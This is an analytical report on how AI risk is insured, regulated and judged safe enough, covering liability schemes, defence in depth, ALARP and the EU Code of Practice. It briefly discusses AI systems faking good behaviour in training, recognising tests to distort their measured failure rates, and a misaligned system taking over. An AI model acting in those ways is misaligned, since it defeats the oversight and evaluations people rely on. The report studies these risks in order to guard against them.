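Until recently most insurance policies did not mention AI, and insurers paid for losses involving it because the wording gave them no grounds to refuse. Lawyers call this "silent AI". In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could handle a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

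*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives a smaller example of the same problem. A badly calibrated AI inspection system on a production line could approve a whole batch of faulty products before anyone noticed, so one error could lead to thousands of identical claims.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording for most American general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes what each one excludes.

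| Form | What it excludes when the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from the customer's products or finished work |

The forms define generative AI broadly, as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. If a restaurant uses a chatbot to write its cleaning rota, the chatbot omits a Tuesday, and a customer slips on a greasy floor, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI. The restaurant would reply that it bought insurance for ordinary accidents like this one. Courts will have to decide many such cases.

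Jergler quotes a lawyer, Alana McMullin, who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the forms and expects insurers to start using them soon. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. But Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market that still has no clear standard, where most insurers' policies still don't mention AI.

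John Doyle, who runs Marsh, a large insurance broker, argues that a broad AI exclusion would create "real confusion and uncertainty". Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that Doyle had seen very few claims so far and wanted to understand how the risks might accumulate. His colleague Nick Studer said that AI is often just a new element in an old risk, and that nobody will be able to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in broad policies, but Studer's point seems right.

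A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy that can pay out when a product performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Such a decline is sensible to insure because the assessment produces a failure rate the insurer can use to set a price.

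The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, combines insurance with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. An auditor checks the customer's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent fail, such as by jailbreaking it or getting it to leak data. An agent that does well should be cheaper to insure. As with any failure-rate test, the results may not hold after the agent changes, so the insurer has to keep testing it.

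These policies are still unusual. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, who says that most companies have bought no AI-specific policy and that insurers are removing AI cover from old policies faster than they are adding it to new ones. Kenneally's company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has a reason to stress the gap, but her description fits the other reports. Many businesses will now have to pay for losses involving AI themselves, whether or not they have realised it.

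### Nuclear accidents and cyberwar

Insurers have faced very large, hard-to-measure risks before. In the 1950s American companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because no insurer would cover the worst accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since revised and in 2024 extended to 2065. The present system has three layers:

1. The operator of a large nuclear power station buys $500 million of private insurance.
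2. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all such reactors in the country share the excess, up to about $166 million for each reactor. This brings the total to around $16 billion.
3. The industry owes nothing beyond that sum, and Congress decides how to pay for the rest.

In exchange for the limit, victims of a serious accident do not have to prove that the operator was negligent. The money also covers the operator's suppliers, so victims do not need to work out which company was to blame. The second layer gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety, since an accident at one power station could cost them all money.

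The system has never had to cover a worst-case accident. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million. The Japanese government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than $100 billion, and an American accident on that scale would leave taxpayers or victims to pay most of the cost. The limit on liability therefore works as a subsidy and weakens operators' incentive to prevent the largest accidents.

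A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. If five leading developers had to raise $16 billion between them, each would owe $3.2 billion. The largest could afford that, but five members cannot spread risk as well as the owners of more than 90 reactors. Their models may also share faults because developers use similar methods and data.

Cyber insurers dealt with extreme losses by excluding them. In 2017 NotPetya, malware that the US and British governments attributed to Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, but its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck, ruling that the exclusion's wording referred to traditional warfare, and the parties settled in 2024.

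Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. The exclusion protects insurers from a loss that could bankrupt many of them at once, but it doesn't make such an attack less likely, and it leaves customers without cover for the worst attacks. To apply the exclusion, an insurer also has to show that a government was behind the attack, which may take months and depend on secret intelligence.

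The AI exclusions resemble the war exclusions in purpose but are much broader. The new war exclusions apply only to catastrophic attacks by states, while CG 40 47 excludes both ordinary accidents involving AI, such as a fall on a restaurant's greasy floor, and the failure of a model that half the economy uses. It would make more sense for insurers to cover the ordinary accidents and exclude, or cap, losses that hit thousands of customers at once.

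### The case for liability and compulsory insurance

Insurers can influence developers only if developers expect to pay for the harm they cause. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that under present American law they often would not have to pay. A victim usually has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult if nobody knows how to make the system safe. Weil favours strict liability for the distinctive dangers of advanced AI, which would make the developer pay even if it had been careful. The company that spent $100,000 on security would then have to count the strangers' losses as well as its own, which would give it a reason to spend $532,000.

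This does not help with a catastrophe so large that the developer could never pay. Weil's answer is to charge for it in advance, through lawsuits over smaller accidents that reveal the same danger:

1. Suppose releasing a system creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million.
2. The system also has a 1% chance of causing a related but much smaller accident, which does $5 million of damage.
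3. If the smaller accident happens, the court awards the victims $5 million and adds punitive damages of $100 million ÷ 1%, or $10 billion.
4. Before release, the developer faces a 1% chance of paying $10 billion, which on average is $100 million, the same as the expected harm from the catastrophe.

To do this calculation, a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The award in the example is also 2,000 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional, so the proposal would probably need a change in the law. Some warning incidents also hurt nobody. The malicious code in AISI's exercise did no known damage, so a court would have had little or nothing to compensate.

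Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes liability rules for AI modeled on those for nuclear power. Leading developers would have strict but limited liability for the most serious AI accidents, nobody else would be liable for them, and developers would have to buy insurance. They would pay premiums before any accident, so even a developer that could never pay for a disaster would bear some of its cost.

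Trout also hopes insurers would correct a bias towards optimism. If several developers estimate the danger of the same technology, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, and that estimate is probably too low. An insurer with its own money at stake has a reason to check it.

Whether insurers make their customers safer is an open question. Encouragingly, insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose researchers crash-test cars and have checked Waymo's safety record. But the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do much less to reduce risk than people suppose. One problem is that safety research is expensive, and competitors can use the results without paying for them. An insurer may also find it easier to raise the premium or exclude the risk, which is mostly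 what insurers have done with AI so far.

### Losses that nobody can pay

A company can't pay out more than it has. If a developer worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders lose their whole investment and most of the damage is never paid for. The developer therefore has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one. Compulsory insurance raises this limit but doesn't remove it, because insurers' capital is limited too. Aon estimated that all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had a little over $700 billion of capital in 2025, which also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

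Trout addresses this in a second paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), which proposes making the government the insurer of last resort. Developers would pay the government a fee based on the risk they create, and the government would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. The fees would help pay for safety research. The scheme can work even if the government cannot cover the loss, because the fee is meant to change developers' behaviour beforehand.

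The fee is hard to set. If experts put the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at 0.1%, the fee should be $10 billion a year. If they put it at 1%, the fee should be $100 billion, which would stop most developers. Experts' estimates differ at least tenfold, and some experts, like Dalrymple, have changed their own greatly without any catastrophe to learn from, so combining the estimates in a survey would not produce a reliable number.

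Money also can't undo some kinds of harm. When courts award compensation for a death, it may help the family, but it can't restore what they lost. If an engineered disease killed millions of people, or AI systems permanently took control, there might be no working court to order compensation and no insurer left to pay it. Liability can help with such harms only by making developers more careful in advance. Weil and Trout both design their proposals to do this, but a developer that can afford the fee may treat it as permission to take the risk.

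## Which standard suits which risk

A chatbot that sometimes gets film dates wrong may be built on a model that could help someone make a weapon, and no single standard suits both problems. The choice of standard depends mainly on six features of the risk, though applying any of them mechanically can lead to the wrong choice.

### Six features that matter

When attackers adapt to a defence, past results are a poor guide to future ones. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses numerical estimates for accidents but not for sabotage. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that an "intelligent adversary" acts in a planned way that is not suited to such estimates. Security decisions depend instead on who might attack, how attractive and vulnerable the target is, and how bad the consequences could be. But adaptation does not always rule out using a failure rate.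 Criminals who steal card details keep changing their methods, yet banks still manage fraud by counting it, because new losses show up quickly.

The right standard depends most on whether people can still correct a system once it has started to fail. Irreversible harm calls for stronger evidence in advance, but people accept a failure rate for cars even though road deaths are irreversible, partly because a robotaxi company can take its fleet off the road after a few bad crashes. A developer that has released a model's weights can't make that kind of correction, because it can't recall the copies.

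A limit on each loss may not limit the total. If a company caps its AI agent's payments at $2,000 and a million customers each run a copy, one email that fools every copy could cost $2 billion. Also limiting how much all the copies together can pay in an hour would help, but it would delay some legitimate payments on busy days.

Copies of one model tend to fail together. Using several different models makes it less likely that they all fail at once, but more likely that at least one does. Suppose a bank runs a different model in each of its ten branches, and each model has an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that all ten are flawed is one in 10 billion, compared with 10% if every branch used the same model. But the chance that at least one is flawed rises from 10% to about 65%, and an attacker can look for the weak branch.

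Developers can't count failures or patch jailbreaks they don't notice. But noticing a failure is much less useful if nobody can do anything about it. A company might discover within an hour that someone has copied its model's weights and still have no way to get them back.

Finally, a proof requires a specification. "Do not help anyone build a biological weapon" is too vague to check exactly, while "do not answer questions containing the word virus" is easy to check. The second rule would block vaccine researchers but miss a poisoner who asked about bacteria. A specification is useful only if it closely matches the harm people care about and preserves most of the system's benefits.

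### Six risks compared

The table applies these features to six risks.

| Risk | Features that decide it | Best available standard | What it leaves open | Who would dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements in ordinary use | Usually no attacker; most errors do limited harm; many go unnoticed | Failure rate, measured on a sample of real use | Rare but serious errors, and errors that graders miss | Navaie, who doubts that any finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance |
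| Prompt injection in a browsing agent | Attackers adapt; copies fail together; people can specify some of the harms | A fix for a short list of serious harms, and a failure rate under adaptive attack for the rest | Misleading content, and harms missing from the list | Willison, who thinks a defence with exceptions fails |
| Help with biological weapons | Attackers adapt; harm is irreversible and has no clear limit; no good specification exists | Attack cost, for the cheapest route to the same help | Skilled groups with one gap in their knowledge | Mowshowitz, who thinks one good answer might be enough for such a group |
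| Leaks of training data | Harm is irreversible and often unnoticed; people can specify protection for each record | Proof, through differential privacy with a small ε | Facts that appear in many records | Developers who think the added noise costs too much accuracy |
| Theft of a model's weights | Attackers may include governments; nobody can recall a stolen copy | Attack cost, supported by hard limits on data leaving the machines | Insiders who can change the limits, and distillation | Companies that see theft as a commercial loss and would apply the economic standard |
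| Takeover by a misaligned system | The system may adapt; failure may be irreversible and go unnoticed until too late; no full specification exists | None is adequate. The best is a safety case that relies mainly on what the system cannot do | What happens when the system becomes more capable | Garriga-Alonso, who thinks current methods are good enough, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants development to stop |

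The right standard for leaks of training data depends on how private the data is. A hospital that trains a model on patients' letters has good reason to demand a proof against leaks, because patients can't take back a secret and may never learn that it got out. A developer that trains on public web pages could reasonably settle for a failure rate, measured by planting invented sentences in the training data and counting how often testers get the model to repeat them. That test might miss leaks that a more skilled attacker could cause, but repeating a public page usually does less harm.

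A simple fix can support a claim about how long it would take to steal a model's weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the computers holding them can send out at most 50 gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled the whole connection would need 40 days to copy everything, which gives the company time to notice. The limit works however clever the thief is, as long as the thief can't switch it off, compress the weights or steal a disk that holds them.

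None of the four standards suits takeover risk well. Nobody can specify everything that a superintelligent system should avoid, and a system that recognises tests may distort its measured failure rate. Attack cost is a poor measure when the attacker is the model itself and its abilities are growing. The remaining standard is the argument that the system is unable to take over, which METR also found the most convincing. Once a system is too capable for that argument, its developer needs to keep it away from anything it could irreversibly damage, or not run it.

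### How well layers of defence work together

Developers often combine several imperfect defences, a practice known as defence in depth. Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three miss exactly the same attacks, the share is still 10%, and the second and third safeguards add nothing.

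Real safeguards probably fall in between. Suppose that 2% of attacks use a trick that beats all three, and that the safeguards' other failures are independent. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attacks overall, but the three together miss about 2.05%, roughly 20 times as many as if all their failures were independent. The second safeguard misses about 27% of the attacks that got past the first, and the third misses about 77% of those that got past both. Developers should therefore measure how well each layer stops the attacks that beat the others, since its success rate against ordinary attacks can be very misleading.

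Attackers can also design attacks against layered safeguards. *STACK* (2025), a study from the safety organisation FAR.AI, argues that tests with existing attacks could overestimate how robust these safeguards are, because few of those attacks target layered systems. The researchers built several layered systems and designed an attack for them. Layered safeguards therefore still need adaptive tests, as Nasr and colleagues concluded about single defences.

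Defence in depth is also a common strategy against misalignment, where shared failures may be harder to find. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in 10 billion cases, while ten perfectly correlated ones would all fail together 10% of the time. They compare seven techniques for aligning AI with seven conditions that might make a technique fail.

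Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training: learning from people's ratings of a model's answers, learning from another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged that the same five conditions could defeat all three. One is that a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour, and another is that judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it. A developer who uses all three may therefore have much less protection than one would expect from three techniques.

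Two other techniques looked more complementary. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Of the seven conditions, Dung and Mai thought only dangerous generalisation from training clearly threatened both.

They call the analysis exploratory, and it relies on reasoned judgements, not measurements. Two techniques that share a weakness may still fail in different cases. But the analysis is a useful correction to judging safety by the number of layers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already recommended safety measures with uncorrelated failures and warned that they might be hard to find.

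Combining different standards can work better than stacking similar safeguards. Suppose an email agent reads 100,000 hostile messages a year and obeys 0.1% of them, or 100. If ordinary software limits the damage from each to $50, the company can lose at most $5,000 a year. Without the limit, any one of the 100 could empty a bank account. Only the limit has to work every time, and an insurer could easily price the remaining risk.

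### Britain's "reasonably practicable" rule

Regulators of dangerous industries have long had to decide how much risk is acceptable. British law generally requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists call the result ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal held in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949 that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

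*ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

Most cases fall between these. HSE describes a starting point that nuclear inspectors took from evidence to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. An operator is expected to adopt a safety measure unless it costs more than three times its benefits for risks to workers, twice its benefits for low risks to the public, or ten times for high ones. A measure that costs £8 million and would prevent £1 million of harm on average would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Under these rules of thumb, an operator could also reject it if the public faced a low risk, but would have to adopt it if the risk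 was high. HSE stresses that there is no fixed formula and that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the only argument.

ALARP works quite well for choosing between fixes and mitigations. ONR expects operators to look first for ways to avoid a hazard, and to mitigate its consequences only as a last resort. An operator therefore has to adopt a fix unless it is grossly expensive for what it achieves, in which case the operator must use the best mitigation available. By this test, a website would have to use parameterised queries, which cost almost nothing. An AI company could argue that a fix was not reasonably practicable because it made the company's agent useless, but the company would have to demonstrate this.

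HSE also openly accepts that the rule will not prevent every accident. ONR distinguishes tolerable risks, which people live with for some benefit while trying to reduce them, from acceptable risks, which they are content to leave as they are. Most nuclear activities fall into the tolerable group. It would be more honest to call many AI problems "tolerable for now" than "solved".

The rule is harder to apply to new technology, because inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with established good practice. Where none exists, HSE expects people to weigh the risk against the cost from first principles. If estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ a thousandfold, a rule that compares costs with two or ten times the benefits will do little to determine which precautions are required. HSE also warns inspectors not to treat a standard as reasonably practicable just because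 a few employers have adopted it. If an AI regulator took the same view, competitors would not automatically have to copy one developer's excellent safeguards.

### Numerical thresholds for frontier AI

Some industries have numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour and the British nuclear industry's limits for the risk of death, which is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

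Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly use capability thresholds instead. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer has to add specified safeguards or stop. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks of this kind. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that the thresholds are largely qualitative. For example, "meaningful uplift" for someone making a biological weapon describes the right concern but doesn't set a number that anyone could enforce.

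A capability is also only part of a risk. Suppose a regulator decided that a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. To check this, someone would have to estimate several things. With invented figures:

1. Twenty groups a year try to get the model's help.
2. Five per cent of them get past the safeguards, so on average one group succeeds in getting help.
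3. The help raises that group's chance of carrying out the attack by one percentage point.
4. The added risk is about 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times the limit.

If only two groups try, and the help adds a tenth of a percentage point, the risk is 1 in 10,000 and just meets the limit. Nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth. A numerical threshold would still be useful, because people could see that they disagree about the number of groups or the value of the help, when they might otherwise argue about the word "meaningful".

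Many developers avoid the problem by estimating marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as the developer's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that absolute risk can then rise without anyone detecting it. If each of ten successive models is 10% riskier than the one before, every comparison shows a modest increase, but the last model is about 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline.

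Competition can have the same effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the developer's threat scenarios. Once a competitor releases a similar model, the developer could conclude that its own model has fallen below the threshold, even though nothing has become safer. Developers can reasonably consider what attackers can already get elsewhere, but somebody also needs to track the total risk.

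*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no widely agreed criteria for when an AI risk becomes intolerable. It cites SB 53, a 2025 California law, as a sign of progress because the law requires frontier developers to specify thresholds for catastrophic risk. Such laws decide who must specify a threshold, which is easier than deciding what the threshold should be.

### The EU's Code of Practice

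The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI, with extra duties for developers of the models most likely to cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led, describes one way to comply, but developers may choose another (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

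Companies that sign the safety chapter commit to specifying their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, judging whether each model meets them, and deciding on that basis whether to proceed. The criteria must include a safety margin. Suppose a developer's limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of some disaster, and its tests might understate the danger by a factor of five. An estimate of 1 in 20,000 looks good enough, but the true figure could be 1 in 4,000. The developer should proceed only if its estimate is below 1 in 50,000. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave such margins out. (Ziosi was also a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code.)

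Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models already on the market when the rules began in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

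The arrangement is flexible, which suits a technology that changes every few months, but two companies can sign the same Code, choose very different limits and each claim to have met its own. The Commission could correct this by examining the models if it has enough staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the evaluation unit, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

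### The cost of demanding too much or too little

People who prefer mitigations worry that a demand for fixes will block useful defences. If a hospital refuses to install a detector that stops 95% of attacks because it doesn't stop them all, its patients are worse off. The demand can also encourage dishonesty. When customers want to hear that a problem is gone, a company that claims to remove it will outsell one that claims only to reduce it. David C advises buyers to beware of anyone who claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how they reduce it.

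This is a good objection to accepting only a fix, but it doesn't show that a mitigation is enough. A hospital can install the detector and still keep its AI agent away from patients' prescriptions.

The opposite worry is that each improvement will lead people to use AI more, and for more dangerous tasks, until the total harm is worse than before. Suppose an agent does a million risky tasks a year and fails on 1% of them, or 10,000. Its developer cuts the failure rate to 0.1%, so customers give it more work, and the number of risky tasks rises to 100 million a year. The agent now fails 100,000 times a year, even though it fails on each task a tenth as often.

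David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, because companies are putting language models into most applications.

Running 100 million tasks instead of a million brings more failures but also more benefits. When the errors are minor, people can compare the two and may reasonably accept the extra failures. Expanding use is much more worrying when the new tasks can cause harm that the old ones couldn't, as when an agent that used to summarise email gets permission to pay bills. The evidence that justified letting it summarise email doesn't show that it can pay bills safely.

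This second worry seems more important for AI because use is growing so quickly. The best response is probably to limit the total expected harm. A company could set a yearly budget of expected harm for a product and require new evidence before giving it more users or more powers. If no budget would be tolerable, David C's advice applies, and the product may be a bad use for a language model.

### Who should declare success

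At present, the company that built an AI system usually decides whether it is safe enough, much as Microsoft decides which flaws in Windows are worth fixing. Developers know their systems best, but they also benefit from judging them safe.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aircraft accidents. But setting the limit does not ensure that the agency judges correctly whether an aircraft meets it. The agency had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A regulator needs the authority to set the limit and enough expertise to check the evidence.

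Independent checks are uncommon in AI safety research too. Navaie found that none of the ten alignment papers in a pilot sample cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample is small and one person coded it, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check extends only to about 28%. Navaie proposes rules for recording evidence so that others can inspect and challenge it, and does not try to certify that a system is safe. This aim is sensible while nobody knows how to certify the most capable systems.

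Companies can separate some of the roles internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. This should make it harder for the manager who wants to launch a product to be the only person who judges its safety. But all four groups work for a company that loses money if the launch is late.

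For serious risks to the public, the decision to call a problem solved would be better split between organisations. A public authority would set the acceptable level of risk, the developer would provide the evidence, and outside examiners would try to refute it. The examiners would need access to the real system and the right to publish what they found, a right that METR lacked when it reviewed Anthropic's report. The declaration that a problem is solved should also expire, or lapse when the developer changes the model, gives it new powers or learns of an attack that the tests didn't cover.

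This would be excessive for a chatbot that recommends films, because customers can judge the recommendations for themselves and stop using it. A business that deploys an agent exposed to prompt injection can reasonably decide how much of its own money to risk, but not how much of its customers' data.

Takeover is the hardest case because the people at risk live in every country, and most of them have no say over the regulators who supervise the leading developers. Uuk says that Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, with the support of 20 other countries and the EU. Such a body could collect evidence and warn governments, but it could declare the problem solved with authority only if the countries where the developers work let it examine the developers' systems.
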